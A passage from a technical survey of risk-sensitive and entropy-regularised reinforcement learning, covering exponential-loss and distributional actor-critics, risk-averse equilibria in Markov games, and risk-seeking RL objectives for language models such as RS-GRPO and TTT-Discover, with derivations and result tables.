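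The pendulum's motion is deterministic once its starting position is known, so Ito and Kashima's theorem implies that the exact optimal policy is the same for every β they tested. The differences in their results must come from the networks, for instance because the actor draws from a squashed normal distribution and cannot match the Gibbs policy exactly, or from chance in training. For each β, Ito and Kashima tested one selected policy in 20 trials of 100 runs, so the spread they report doesn't include variation between trained agents.

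### Working with logarithms of exponentials

The Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic (rsEAC), which Granados and Pacheco published in February 2026, keeps the exponential loss but controls the size of its gradients. They first tried a critic that outputs exp(βQ) on the task of balancing a pole on a cart. It learned the optimal policy at only one of the four β settings tested (−1, −0.1, 0.1 and 1). Values and gradients almost vanished for negative β and became far too large for positive β. The instability also appeared without neural networks, on a small grid where an agent with a table of values and β = −10 never learned to reach its goal.

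The rsEAC critic outputs a number x that approximates βQ(s,a). The target y, on the same scale, is βr plus γ times the output for the next state. The loss is still (e^x − e^y)², so the sampled targets remain unbiased. Apart from a constant, its gradient is e^x(e^x − e^y) times the gradient of x. Granados and Pacheco rewrite the first part as

exp(m) · sign(x − y) · (1 − exp(−|x − y|)), where m = x + max(x, y).

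Everything after exp(m) lies between −1 and 1, so only exp(m) can overflow or vanish. The algorithm subtracts the largest m in a batch from each m if β is positive, and the smallest if β is negative. This scales the batch's gradient without changing its direction. The algorithm then clips the result to between −5 and 5. With these changes, the critic learned optimal policies at all four settings in the pole-balancing task.

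However, the clipping can weaken the risk adjustment. Near convergence, m is about 2βQ, so clipping begins when the values in a batch differ by more than 2.5/|β|, which is 250 at β = −0.01. Transitions beyond the limit all have the same weight. The rest of the gradient is symmetric for errors above and below the target, so the critic learns the midpoint of two equally likely outcomes when both reach the limit. For the gamble, it would again learn 1.2 instead of 0.606. For negative β, the clipped transitions come from the lowest-valued states in the batch, which matter most to a risk-averse agent.

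rsEAC has no policy temperature. It builds on TD3, an actor-critic method with a deterministic policy, and adds normally distributed noise to the actions for exploration. This is close to the τ → 0 case, because the agent gets no reward for its randomness. The target also includes a small amount of noise in the next action. That noise is inside the exponential average, so β treats it as risk along with the environment's own randomness.

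Granados and Pacheco tested rsEAC on simulated robots whose reward became noisy in part of the space. In an inverted-pendulum task, an agent with β = 1 spent its time in the noisy region and one with β = −1 avoided it, and both earned high returns. They also trained agents on Swimmer, HalfCheetah and Ant, choosing β from −0.05, −0.01 and −0.0025, and plotted the returns over ten seeds. The rsEAC agents rarely entered the noisy regions and outperformed an earlier actor-critic for the entropic measure on all three tasks. Their final returns were higher than those of a mean-variance method on Ant and similar on the other two tasks.

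These tasks are a better test of whether an agent responds to risk than of how much reward it will give up to avoid it. The robot earns the same reward for moving in either direction, so it can avoid the noisy side while giving up little reward. On HalfCheetah the noise has a standard deviation of 10, which at β = −0.01 is equivalent to losing 0.5 per step. Because the two directions are otherwise equal, even a small penalty can determine which one the robot chooses.

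### Distributional critics and tail levels

Another group of algorithms learns the whole distribution of returns instead of a single value. *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (Choi, Dance and colleagues, 2021) builds on distributional SAC (DSAC), whose critic estimates quantiles of the return. The loss for the 10% quantile, for example, weights overestimates nine times as heavily as underestimates. Each sampled next state contributes its own quantiles to the training data, so the critic learns the spread due to transition risk without exponentials.

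The actor then replaces Q with a risk measure of the learned distribution. For CVaR, the tail level b is the fraction of worst returns that CVaR averages, so b = 1 is risk-neutral. Choi and colleagues write b as β, but it isn't the risk parameter of the entropic measure. They give it to both the actor and the critic as an extra input, so a user can change a running robot's caution without retraining. In navigation tasks, their agent performed better and more safely than the baselines.

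The CVaR tail level b has no units. For the gamble, b = 0.67 and β = −1 give about the same value, 0.61. If both payoffs double, the CVaR doubles to 1.21, but the entropic value rises only to 0.685. A designer who rescales the rewards therefore has to adjust τ but not b, and there is no product like βτ for comparing b and τ.

The entropy bonus does enter the return whose risk DSAC measures. Its critic learns the distribution of

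Σ γ^t [r_t − τ log π(a_t|s_t)].

This can hide the agent's mistakes, because the bonus offsets differences in reward between actions, as in the log-probability objective. In the earlier example with two actions that return 1 and 0, the worst tenth of the Gibbs policy's rewards average 0 at τ = 0.5. With the bonus included, every draw scores the same, so the risk measure doesn't reflect the agent's random errors.

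### Measuring risk on the reward alone

Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, argue that risk adjustments make sense for rewards but not for entropy. They suggest that mixing rewards and entropy in a soft critic can degrade performance, and they propose separating them in future work.

Their own algorithms use spectral risk measures, which weight the quantiles of the return and give the worst ones the most weight. CVaR is a special case. They also apply the measure once, to the whole return, whereas DSAC applies it afresh at every decision. For CVaR at level b, the method starts with an estimate q of the return's b-quantile and trains the policy to maximise the average of

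q + min(G − q, 0)/b,

where G is the total return. It then updates q from the new distribution of returns and repeats. The agent has to know its accumulated reward and the elapsed discount, because both determine whether the total will fall below q.

The table compares DSAC, DSAC with risk applied at every decision, and Moghimi and Ku's version of TD3. Each cell gives the average score, followed by the average over the worst 10% of runs for HIV treatment or the worst 20% for the robots. A random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

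| Task | DSAC | DSAC with risk at each decision | TD3 with risk of the whole return |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | 81 / 28 | 88 / 31 | 100 / 54 |
| HalfCheetah | 81 / 68 | 79 / 70 | 98 / 93 |
| Hopper | 62 / 53 | 54 / 47 | 101 / 99 |
| Walker2D | 76 / 31 | 80 / 27 | 97 / 94 |

Adding a risk measure to DSAC changed the tail score only slightly, raising it on two tasks and lowering it on the other two. These changes are within the variation between the five seeds run for each method, so the table doesn't show that the entropy bonus caused harm. The third method scored much higher, but it has no entropy bonus and measures risk differently. Ordinary TD3, without any risk measure, already had better tail scores than DSAC on all three robot tasks.

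Moghimi and Ku isolated one of these differences on a trading task by running TD3 with the same spectral measure applied either once or at every decision. Applying it at every decision made the policy more conservative and lowered its average return. Neither version had an entropy bonus, so repeated risk adjustments may explain at least part of DSAC's disadvantage.

Even without the entropy bonus, the measured return would include randomness from the agent's own actions. In the two-action example, the worst tenth of rewards would correctly be 0, but only because the agent explores. A risk-averse critic would therefore lower that state's value, even though an agent that stopped exploring could get a return of 1 there every time. To measure transition risk alone, the algorithm would have to average over the agent's actions before applying the risk measure, as the chance-only objective does.

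Moghimi and Ku's algorithm for recorded data already keeps the policy penalty separate. It maximises the spectral risk measure of the rewards while limiting the KL divergence from the policy that produced the data. The resulting policy is proportional to

π_data(a|s) exp(A(s,a)/λ),

where A is the risk-adjusted advantage of an action over the policy's average. The multiplier λ is a policy temperature, with the data's policy as the reference. No log-probability enters the return that the risk measure sees.

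The closest baseline is advantage-weighted actor-critic, which updates its policy in a similar way but ignores risk. Compared with it, the risk-averse version raised the tail score from 3 to 10 on HIV treatment, from 37 to 48 on HalfCheetah and from 28 to 43 on Walker2D, and the average score rose on all three. On Hopper the tail score fell from 46 to 43. Scores on the robot tasks varied a lot between seeds. Moghimi and Ku warn that estimates of the lowest quantiles rest on few samples, so putting more weight on them can make learning noisier.

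### A risk term in an adversary's reward

The word "risk-sensitive" in an algorithm's name doesn't always refer to the distribution of returns. Wu and colleagues use two SAC agents, one of which controls a robot while the other disturbs it. Each has its own critics and its own temperature. If r is the robot's reward, the adversary receives

−[r + R(s)],

where R(s) is a hand-designed measure of danger in the current state. For a walking robot, it can grow as the torso drops below a chosen height. The formula for R contains weights called β, but they set the importance of different warning signs and do not act as exponents on a random return.

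R lowers the adversary's reward when the robot is already unstable, which gives the adversary less reason to knock it over. Wu and colleagues introduced R because the robot learns little from constant falls. They also penalised the squared gap between the two critics' estimates, relative to the size of those estimates, to limit the underestimation caused by taking the minimum. On a simulated running task with five seeds, weakening attacks in dangerous states gave higher and more consistent returns than attacking without regard to danger, while strengthening attacks in those states destabilised training.

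## Games: when the uncertainty is another player

When β acts at a chance node, the agent values an action as if something could shift the odds, although the odds stay the same. If another player chooses the outcome, that player can actually shift them. In *Balancing Two-Player Stochastic Games with Soft Q-Learning*, Grau-Moya, Leibfried and Bou-Ammar (2018) use β as the opponent's inverse temperature. They wanted computer-game opponents of adjustable strength, because people lose interest in an opponent they can never beat.

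### A helpful or hostile opponent

In each state the player draws an action a from its policy π while the opponent draws b from its own policy σ. Both actions affect the reward and the next state. With reference policies ρ and ρ_o, the backup is

V(s) = max_π ext_σ { Σ π(a)σ(b) Q(s,a,b) − τ KL(π‖ρ) − (1/β) KL(σ‖ρ_o) },

Q(s,a,b) = r(s,a,b) + γ E[V(s′)].

The opponent helps the player if β is positive, which makes "ext" a maximum, and works against the player if β is negative. The size of β sets how far the opponent departs from its reference policy, which it follows exactly at β = 0. With τ near zero, the game becomes a team game between perfect players as β → +∞ and a zero-sum game between perfect players as β → −∞.

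Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that the game has a unique value, meaning that the order of the two optimisations doesn't matter. This is obvious when both are maximisations. For negative β, the expression in braces is concave in π and convex in σ, so the minimax theorem allows the maximum and minimum to be swapped. They also prove that repeated backups converge, with each backup multiplying the error by at most γ, as it does for uncertain models.

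To compute the player's policy, however, they use the formula

V(s) = τ log Σ_a ρ(a|s) { Σ_b ρ_o(b|s) exp(βQ(s,a,b)) }^(1/(βτ)).

This is the chance-node backup with the opponent's reference policy in place of the transition probabilities. It reweights the probabilities of the opponent's action b separately for each player action a, as if the opponent saw a before choosing. The theorem about the unique value, however, concerns simultaneous choices.

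Matching pennies shows the difference. The player and the opponent each pick heads or tails, and the player wins 1 if the picks match and 0 otherwise. At τ = 1 and β = −1, the simultaneous game is worth 0.5 to the player. The formula gives 0.38, and the corresponding formula for the opponent's policy, which lets the player move second, implies a value of 0.62. Backups with the formula still converge, but to the value of a slightly different game.

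### Estimating the opponent from its moves

The first experiment used a 5×6 grid where the player earned 1 for picking up an object and −0.02 for each move. The player and its opponent could block each other, so a perfect adversary could always keep the player away from the object. With 1/τ = 20, the player earned little against strongly hostile opponents and much more against weak or helpful ones. With 1/τ = 5, it earned slightly less. The same pattern appeared in Pong, where a neural network estimated Q for all 81 pairs of actions. At 1/τ = 20, the player lost on average to an opponent with β = −50.

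A player who doesn't know β can estimate it from the opponent's moves. In the model, the opponent follows a Gibbs policy with β in place of 1/τ, and the value of each move b includes a soft maximum over the player's replies. The algorithm adjusts β by gradient steps to make the observed moves more likely. In the grid world, it recovered true values of 5 and −10 from three different starting guesses. Estimating one number takes much less data than estimating a whole policy, but if the opponent doesn't fit the model, the result is only the β whose policy is closest to the opponent's.

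Grau-Moya and colleagues then matched the player's strength to the opponent's by setting 1/τ to the estimated |β| plus a chosen margin. In Pong, a margin near zero produced an even game.

### Two parameters for each player

So far both players have shared one reward function, which one of them may try to minimise. In most games each player has its own payoffs. The standard solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only its own, but computing one is intractable in general even for two players.

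Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024), in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, instead study players who choose somewhat randomly and dislike the risk that comes from the other players' randomness. Player 1 maximises

(1/β₁) log Σ_b π₂(b) exp( β₁ Σ_a π₁(a) R₁(a,b) ) − τ₁ ν(π₁),

where R₁ is its payoff, β₁ is negative and ν penalises uneven policies. Player 2 has its own R₂, τ₂ and β₂. If each policy is the best reply to the other, the pair is a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium. (Mazumdar and colleagues write ε for τ and τ for −β.)

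The player averages over its own actions before applying the exponential, so it can reduce its risk by randomising. In matching pennies, an even mix wins half the time whatever the other player does. Mazumdar and colleagues note that an equilibrium might not exist if players also counted their own randomness as risk. They also analyse a version that applies the risk measure to each of the player's actions separately and then averages the results, as the chance-node backup does.

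### The condition on βτ

For two players, they prove that learning algorithms can find an equilibrium efficiently, whatever the payoffs, if

(β₁τ₁)(β₂τ₂) ≥ 1.

The proof gives each player an imaginary adversary, who picks that player's pessimistic belief (p₁ or p₂) about the other player's policy. Player 1's payoff then depends only on π₁ and p₁, and whatever player 1 gains, its adversary loses, so the payoffs cancel when the four objectives are added. The real players still affect each other through the adversaries' penalties, such as (1/|β₁|) KL(p₁‖π₂), but these don't contain the payoffs.

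What remains is a question of curvature. As a function of π₂, this penalty contains −(1/|β₁|) Σ p₁(b) log π₂(b), which curves in a direction that could create extra equilibria. Player 2's own penalty can offset it. Suppose ν is the log-barrier, −Σ log π(b), which grows without limit as any action's probability approaches zero. Since p₁(b) is at most one, a barrier of weight 1/|β₁| is always enough. The proof may also give player 2's objectives a weight w relative to player 1's, so it needs

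wτ₂ ≥ 1/|β₁| and τ₁ ≥ w/|β₂|.

Some w satisfies both inequalities exactly when the condition holds. When it does, no-regret algorithms, whose average result approaches that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight, lead to an equilibrium if we average the policies they play. The theorem extends to more than two players under a stricter condition.

The theorem covers the entropic risk measure paired with the log-barrier penalty, and ordinary entropy paired with a risk measure based on the reversed KL divergence. It doesn't cover the entropic risk measure with ordinary entropy, the usual pair in reinforcement learning, because the curvature of the entropy grows too slowly near zero probability. The log-barrier also makes players much more random at the same τ. With τ = 0.1 and two actions worth 1 and 0, a player chooses the worse action 9% of the time under the log-barrier and 0.005% of the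 time under a Gibbs policy.

In *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion*, Zhang and Mazumdar (2026) later weakened the requirement for the same two pairs of penalties to (β₁τ₁)(β₂τ₂) > 1/16 and proved that the equilibrium is then unique. Two identical players therefore need |βτ| > 1/4 instead of |βτ| ≥ 1.

Mazumdar and colleagues also compared the condition with data on how people played 13 games in laboratory experiments. For each game, they found parameters within the permitted region that reproduced average play to within 1%. This shows that the region isn't too narrow to describe people. It is weak evidence that people reason this way, because the model has four parameters, and average play in a game where each player has two actions consists of only two numbers.

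### Matching pennies at two settings

Suppose the winner of matching pennies receives M and the loser nothing, and both players have the same τ and β with the log-barrier. If one player shifts slightly away from an even mix, the other's best reply shifts by

2M/(8τ + |β|M²)

times as much. A factor below one means that successive replies approach the even mix. A factor above one means that they move away from it.

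| Prize M | τ = 1, β = −1 | τ = 0.1, β = −0.1 | τ = 1, β = 0 | τ → 0, β = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 20 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 2.2 | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 3.5 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 25 | 0.02 |

The first setting meets the condition, and the factor stays below one for every prize. The second setting doesn't meet the condition. At M = 1, if the player who wants a mismatch starts by playing heads 60% of the time, the successive best replies are to play heads 69%, 21% and then 15% of the time. Both players end up alternating between 88% and 12% heads. In the first setting, the replies to the same start are 52.2% and then 49.5%, and they quickly settle at 50%.

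The last two columns show why neither parameter is enough by itself. Temperature alone steadies the game only when the prize is small. Risk aversion alone works when the prize is large, because the even mix then removes a lot of risk, but it has little effect on small prizes. With both, the factor is at most 1/√(8|β|τ), so |βτ| above 1/8 is enough to steady this game. In the version that applies the risk measure to each action separately, the bound is 1/(2|β|τ), which requires |βτ| above 1/2.

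More generally, a guarantee that holds for all payoffs can depend only on β₁τ₁ and β₂τ₂, because rescaling payoffs leaves βτ unchanged. If both players are risk-neutral, both products are zero at every temperature, and large enough payoffs bring the game arbitrarily close to the ordinary Nash problem. Under the condition, a designer can trade off the two parameters, and even the two players, against each other, but neither parameter can be zero.

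A game that fails the condition loses a guarantee, but it isn't necessarily hard to solve. Matching pennies still has only one equilibrium in the second setting, the even mix, where each player chooses heads half the time, and other algorithms can find it. If both players win when the coins match, the first setting has only the even mix, but the second has three equilibria at M = 1, with both players choosing heads 12%, 50% or 88% of the time.

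Multiple equilibria are a problem for learning because estimated payoffs contain errors. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) describes a matching game that pays 1 for one option and α for the other. Standard rules for selecting a Nash equilibrium switch from the first option to the second as α passes 1, so a tiny error can reverse both players' policies.

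### Games without a last step

In a game with a fixed number of steps, a planner can work backwards and solve a small matrix game in every state. *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (Zhang and Mazumdar, 2025) extends this method to discounted games with no end. Its backup computes the next state's value at the equilibrium of the matrix game whose payoffs are the current Q-values in that state.

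For repeated backups to converge, a small change in Q must not change the equilibrium much. Zhang and Mazumdar assume that the combined game of players and adversaries has curvature of at least α, whatever the payoffs. The equilibrium is then unique, and its policies move by at most 2(√A₁ + √A₂)/α per unit change in payoffs, where A₁ and A₂ are the numbers of actions. Q-learning converges to an equilibrium if

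γ ≤ α / [α + 2L(√A₁ + √A₂)],

where L limits how steeply the risk penalty rises as the pessimistic belief moves away from the other player's policy.

The guarantee holds for all payoffs, but only for small discount factors. A penalty with curvature α everywhere must become steep somewhere, so α is at most L/√2. With two actions per player, this limits γ to at most 1/9, so a reward two steps ahead counts for about 1% of an immediate one. The penalty must also satisfy the triangle inequality, which rules out the KL divergence and therefore the entropic risk measure.

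Zhang and Mazumdar's 2026 paper extends the result to the KL divergence with the log-barrier, again only for γ below a threshold. It also replaces the exact solution of each matrix game with gradient steps, updating the policies faster than the Q-values. In a one-step game between an inspector and someone who may break the rules, gradient descent without either penalty did not converge. With τ = 0.2, more risk-averse players converged faster. In a grid-world game with a temptation to defect, ten risk-averse training runs converged faster and more consistently than ten risk-neutral ones. Some experiments didn't meet the condition on βτ, so mild risk aversion can help even without the guarantee.

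Gonzales and colleagues use the pair that the 2024 theorem leaves out, entropic risk with ordinary entropy. Their learning guarantee takes the accuracy of the equilibrium solver as given. In their bound, a higher τ increases the learning error, while the solver can be less precise when β is more negative. They also give each player a separate risk measure for chance in the environment, since the environment's odds stay fixed while opponents change their policies as they learn. In coordination tasks, their agents did about as well as Nash-based agents with the partners they had trained with, and much better with unfamiliar partners.

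## Risk-seeking training of language models with a KL penalty

A language model is a policy that draws an answer y to a prompt with probability π(y). When developers train one by reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, a program usually scores each answer. Many developers also subtract a KL penalty to keep the model close to the base model ρ from which training started. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this penalised objective back to linearly solvable control. (Its β is the weight on the penalty, which is τ here.)

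Several papers from 2025 and 2026 replace the expected reward with the entropic risk measure at a positive β. With the KL penalty, the objective for one prompt is

max_π { (1/β) log E_π[exp(βr(y))] − τ KL(π‖ρ) }.

The score normally depends only on the model's answer, so its only randomness comes from sampling that answer. The training objective is the Shannon objective with the base model as reference, so β still affects the policy.

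Risk-seeking training therefore favors a model that occasionally gives an excellent answer, even if many of its answers are poor. This suits a user who can sample several answers and check them. The usual measure of success in this setting is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is right. Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate.

### One prompt with a right and a wrong answer

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. The base model succeeds with probability p₀ and the trained model with probability p. The reward term is then (1/β) log[1 + p(e^β − 1)]. For a given p, the KL divergence is smallest if the model keeps the base model's relative probabilities among the right answers and among the wrong ones. It then equals

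p log(p/p₀) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − p₀)].

Setting the derivative of the objective with respect to p to zero gives

c(p) = τ { log[p/(1 − p)] − log[p₀/(1 − p₀)] }, where c(p) = (e^β − 1) / (β[1 + p(e^β − 1)]).

The left side measures how strongly the reward pushes the success rate up. The right side measures how strongly the penalty opposes that change, which is zero at the base model and grows as the log-odds of success move away from the base model's value.

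For a risk-neutral model the pull is 1 at every p, so training raises the log-odds by 1/τ. With p₀ = 0.1 and τ = 0.5, the success rate ends at 0.45. With the same p₀ and τ but β = 2, the pull starts at 1.95 and falls to 0.90 at p = 0.40, where the penalty balances it. The pull falls because, once right answers are common, another one adds little to the logarithm of the average exponential.

The table gives final success rates at τ = 0.5, with the initial pull in brackets.

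| Base success rate | β = 0 | β = 2 | β = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.07 (1) | 0.17 (3.0) | 0.10 (12.1) |
| 0.1 | 0.45 (1) | 0.40 (1.95) | 0.24 (1.25) |
| 0.5 | 0.88 (1) | 0.75 (0.76) | 0.60 (0.25) |

Risk-seeking helps learning start on hard prompts, but its effect levels off sooner under the same KL penalty. The pull drops below the risk-neutral value of 1 at p = 1/β − 1/(e^β − 1), which is 0.34 at β = 2. A risk-seeking model reaches a higher final success rate only if the risk-neutral model would have stopped below that point, as in the first row. Otherwise, matching the risk-neutral success rate requires a lower τ. For the middle row at β = 2, lowering τ from 0.5 to 0.41 brings the final rate back to 0.45.

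This also explains how pass@k can rise while pass@1 barely changes. If two prompts have base rates of 0.01 and 0.5, and training on one does not affect the other, the average pass@1 falls only from 0.48 at β = 0 to 0.46 at β = 2, while the average pass@8 rises from 0.72 to 0.89.

For positive β, the reward term is the logarithm of a linear function of π, so it is concave in the policy. The negative KL term is also concave, so the objective has a single maximum. For negative β, the factor 1/β makes the reward term convex, so the objective can have extra local maxima. The pull also grows as the model improves when β is negative. At β = −2, the pull starts at only 0.47 for the middle prompt, and the success rate ends at 0.25.

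### Harder prompts, without the penalty

*Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the common complaint that reinforcement learning raises a language model's pass@1 by concentrating the model on a few solutions it already favoured, so pass@k stagnates or falls.

Their algorithm, RS-GRPO, modifies group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and, in the version they use, gives each answer an advantage equal to its reward minus the group's average. RS-GRPO uses

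A(y) = (1/β) { exp(βr(y)) / (group average of exp(βr)) − 1 }.

For right-or-wrong rewards, this is exactly the ordinary advantage multiplied by c(p), where p is the group's success rate. Yu, Zuo and colleagues (2026) prove this for any group size in *Exploring More, Reasoning Better*. So β shifts the update's weight towards hard prompts without changing which answers it favours within a prompt.

Jiang and colleagues set the coefficients of the KL penalty and the entropy bonus to zero in these experiments. With τ = 0, the best success rate on a single prompt is 1 for every β, so their results concern how learning starts and where it gets stuck. They don't test the saturation in the table above.

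Jiang and colleagues demonstrate the effect on a toy problem with 100 actions and fixed rewards. The policy starts out concentrated around an action worth 0.6, far from the best one, which is worth 1. It found the best action when β was at least 4 and stayed at 0.6 otherwise. They prove that an ordinary gradient step can lower the probability of the best action because it can shift probability to an action that is merely better than average. A step with a large enough β always raises the probability of the best action.

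They also prove that beyond some point a larger β makes the step smaller. The same happens in the one-prompt formula, where the pull at a success rate of 0.1 peaks at 2.19 near β = 3.2 and falls to 1.25 at β = 8.

The table gives average scores over six mathematics benchmarks at β = 2, as pass@1 / pass@32 in per cent.

| Model and training data | Base model | GRPO | RS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DeepMath | 6.7 / 30.5 | 21.4 / 37.5 | 21.3 / 42.0 |
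| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DeepMath | 4.9 / 28.7 | 26.6 / 45.3 | 28.6 / 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 4.9 / 28.7 | 24.5 / 40.0 | 26.4 / 44.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, MATH | 14.8 / 38.4 | 27.7 / 48.1 | 30.3 / 53.1 |

Pass@32 rises by three to five points and pass@1 by up to about two and a half. In the second row, methods that optimise pass@k directly score even higher on pass@32, at 49.8 and 51.0, but their pass@1 is slightly below GRPO's.

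With β = 8, RS-GRPO outperformed GRPO at up to 1,024 answers per problem. For several models, GRPO fell below the untrained base model at more than 256 answers per problem. RS-GRPO did not fall below it for the two Qwen2.5-Math models and Qwen3-4B, but did for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The gains came mostly from problems that GRPO never solved. On the 7B model, 8% of problems went from no correct answers under GRPO to a success rate of up to 0.4 under RS-GRPO, and 3% went the other way. RS-GRPO also occasionally failed on 3% of problems that GRPO always solved, while the reverse was true for 1%. One would expect this pattern from a pull that is strong on hard prompts and weak on easy ones.

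Jiang and colleagues also tracked the policy's entropy during training. It was lowest at β = 0, but it did not rise steadily with β. A positive β does not directly reward or penalize randomness, so there is no reason to expect a steady rise. Raising a success rate from 0.1 to 0.5 makes right and wrong answers more evenly mixed, and raising it further to 0.9 reverses that. A designer who wants a particular level of entropy still needs τ.

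Jiang and colleagues tried decaying β from a high starting value, switching to the ordinary objective partway through training, and using a larger β for harder prompts. None of these gave a better pass@1 than a fixed β = 2.

Yu and colleagues had more success with changing β within each answer. They train diffusion language models, which begin with a fully masked block of text and fill it in over several steps. Their method uses a larger β while most of the block is masked and halves β by the end. On a model with 1.7 billion parameters, pass@1 on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 3.9% with GRPO to 9.6%, and pass@64 rose by about 10 points. The KL penalty is optional in their loss, and they kept the regularisation the same for every method they compared on a given model. However, they chose checkpoints and schedules using the evaluation scores. Their error bars also cover only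 repeated sampling from one trained model, so the size of the gain is less certain than it looks.

### Training on the problem to be solved

Risk-seeking makes most sense when only the best answer counts. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, train a model on a single open problem, such as finding a faster program or a tighter mathematical bound, and keep only the best solution it ever produces. Their method, TTT-Discover, stores earlier solutions and picks promising ones as starting points for new attempts. Each solution s has its own β(s), and an attempt a with reward R(a) gets the weight

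w(a) = exp(β(s)R(a)) / E_π[exp(β(s)R)].

The advantage is

A(a) = w(a) − 1 − λ log[π(a)/ρ(a)],

where ρ is the model before training on the problem. The KL penalty was active, with λ = 0.1 for almost all applications and 0.01 for algorithm design.

This advantage is the gradient of log E_π[exp(βR)] − λ KL(π‖ρ). The logarithm has no factor of 1/β, so λ is not measured in reward per nat. Dividing the objective by β puts it in reward units, and the KL coefficient becomes τ = λ/β. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore fix λ, which is the product βτ.

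Leaving out 1/β also keeps the reward term from fading as β grows. With right-or-wrong rewards and a large β, this term approaches log p plus a constant. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes maximising log p directly, which weights each prompt by 1/p, and uses no KL term.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues found no constant β that worked well across tasks. Too large a value made early training unstable, and too small a value left almost no advantage later, when improvements had become tiny. They therefore choose β(s) separately for each group of attempts from the same starting point, so that the reweighted attempts have a KL divergence of log 2 from equal weights. Putting all the weight evenly on half of the attempts would use up exactly this budget. (If more than half of them tie for the best reward, no β can reach it.)

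If the rewards in a group are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the budget gives β = 1.18/σ. At λ = 0.1, this makes τ about 0.085σ. As the attempts' rewards become more alike, the agent becomes more risk-seeking per unit of reward, and the penalty per nat falls in proportion to σ. Rescaling the rewards changes nothing. If β were constant, τ would stay fixed as the differences in reward shrank, and the penalty would gradually outweigh them.

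They trained gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, for 50 steps of 512 attempts each, which cost about $500 per problem. The table compares the results with the records as of January 2026 and with the best of 25,600 samples from the untrained model. Lower is better in the first four rows.

| Task | Best human | Best earlier AI | Best of 25,600 | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős' minimum overlap, upper bound | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
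| First autocorrelation inequality, upper bound | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| TriMul kernel on an A100 chip, µs | 4,532 | – | 9,220 | 2,198 |
| TriMul kernel on an H100 chip, µs | 1,371 | – | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality, lower bound | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| AtCoder Heuristic Contest 39, score | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | 567,062 |

The method set records in every row except the second autocorrelation inequality. It also failed to beat the best human entries in another kernel competition. In a biology task, removing noise from single-cell data, it scored 0.71 against 0.64 for the best established method, but an evolutionary search with the same untrained model reached 0.70. On the Erdős problem, plain sampling alone beat the earlier record.

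The ablations, all on the H100 kernel, separate the objective from the reuse of earlier solutions.

| Training objective | Earlier solutions reused | Best runtime, µs |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, adaptive β | Yes | 1,203 |
| Exponential, β = 2 | Yes | 1,484 |
| Expected reward | Yes | 1,986 |
| No training | Yes | 2,061 |
| Exponential, adaptive β | No | 5,274 |
| Expected reward | No | 5,329 |

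Reuse matters most. With reuse, training on the expected reward is barely better than not training, and the exponential weights account for most of the remaining gain. Beating the best human kernel also required an adaptive β. These are best runtimes on a single task, so one lucky find could change them, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that a better-tuned β schedule might narrow the gaps. The ablations did not vary the KL penalty.

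*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) later applied the same recipe to the smaller gpt-oss-20b, with the same budget of log 2 and an active penalty of λ = 0.01. But training may not be the best use of the computation. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) improves an external memory and leaves the model's weights unchanged. On three tasks with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, this method beat TTT-Discover's training while using 83–85% less computation.

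### A bonus for what the model has not learned

The exponential weights favour high rewards among the attempts the model already makes, but they give no weight to a kind of solution it never tries. In *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (May 2026), Riaz, Umer and colleagues report that TTT-Discover tends to settle on one family of algorithms, and they add a reward for model uncertainty.

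They train five small sets of extra weights, called adapters, on top of the same frozen model. At each token they compute the entropy of the adapters' average prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. The difference is zero if the adapters agree, even if all of them are unsure, so it isolates what the model has yet to learn. Each attempt's score U is the average over the 7% of its tokens with the most disagreement. After standardising U within the group, they add to the advantage

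0.1 × min(β(s)/2, 10) × (average size of the group's advantages) × U.

The KL penalty towards the base model was active, with λ = 0.01. A further term keeps the adapters different from one another.

In this method, β(s) also scales the exploration bonus. Riaz and colleagues want more exploration as the policy narrows, and they use β(s) as the signal because it rises when the rewards in a group become similar. However, rewards can also be similar when the solutions differ. When β(s) is below its cap, doubling all rewards halves both β(s) and the bonus but leaves the rest of the advantage unchanged.

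They ran both methods on Qwen3-8B with only 384 attempts per problem. The last two columns give the entropy, in bits, of the mix of algorithm families at the end of training.

| Problem (higher reward is better) | Best reward, TTT-Discover | Best reward, with bonus | Entropy, TTT-Discover | Entropy, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | 0.6381 | 0.6406 | 0.70 | 1.71 |
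| Second autocorrelation inequality | 0.8532 | 0.8563 | 0.50 | 1.12 |
| Packing 26 circles | 2.6302 | 2.6359 | 0.70 | 1.23 |
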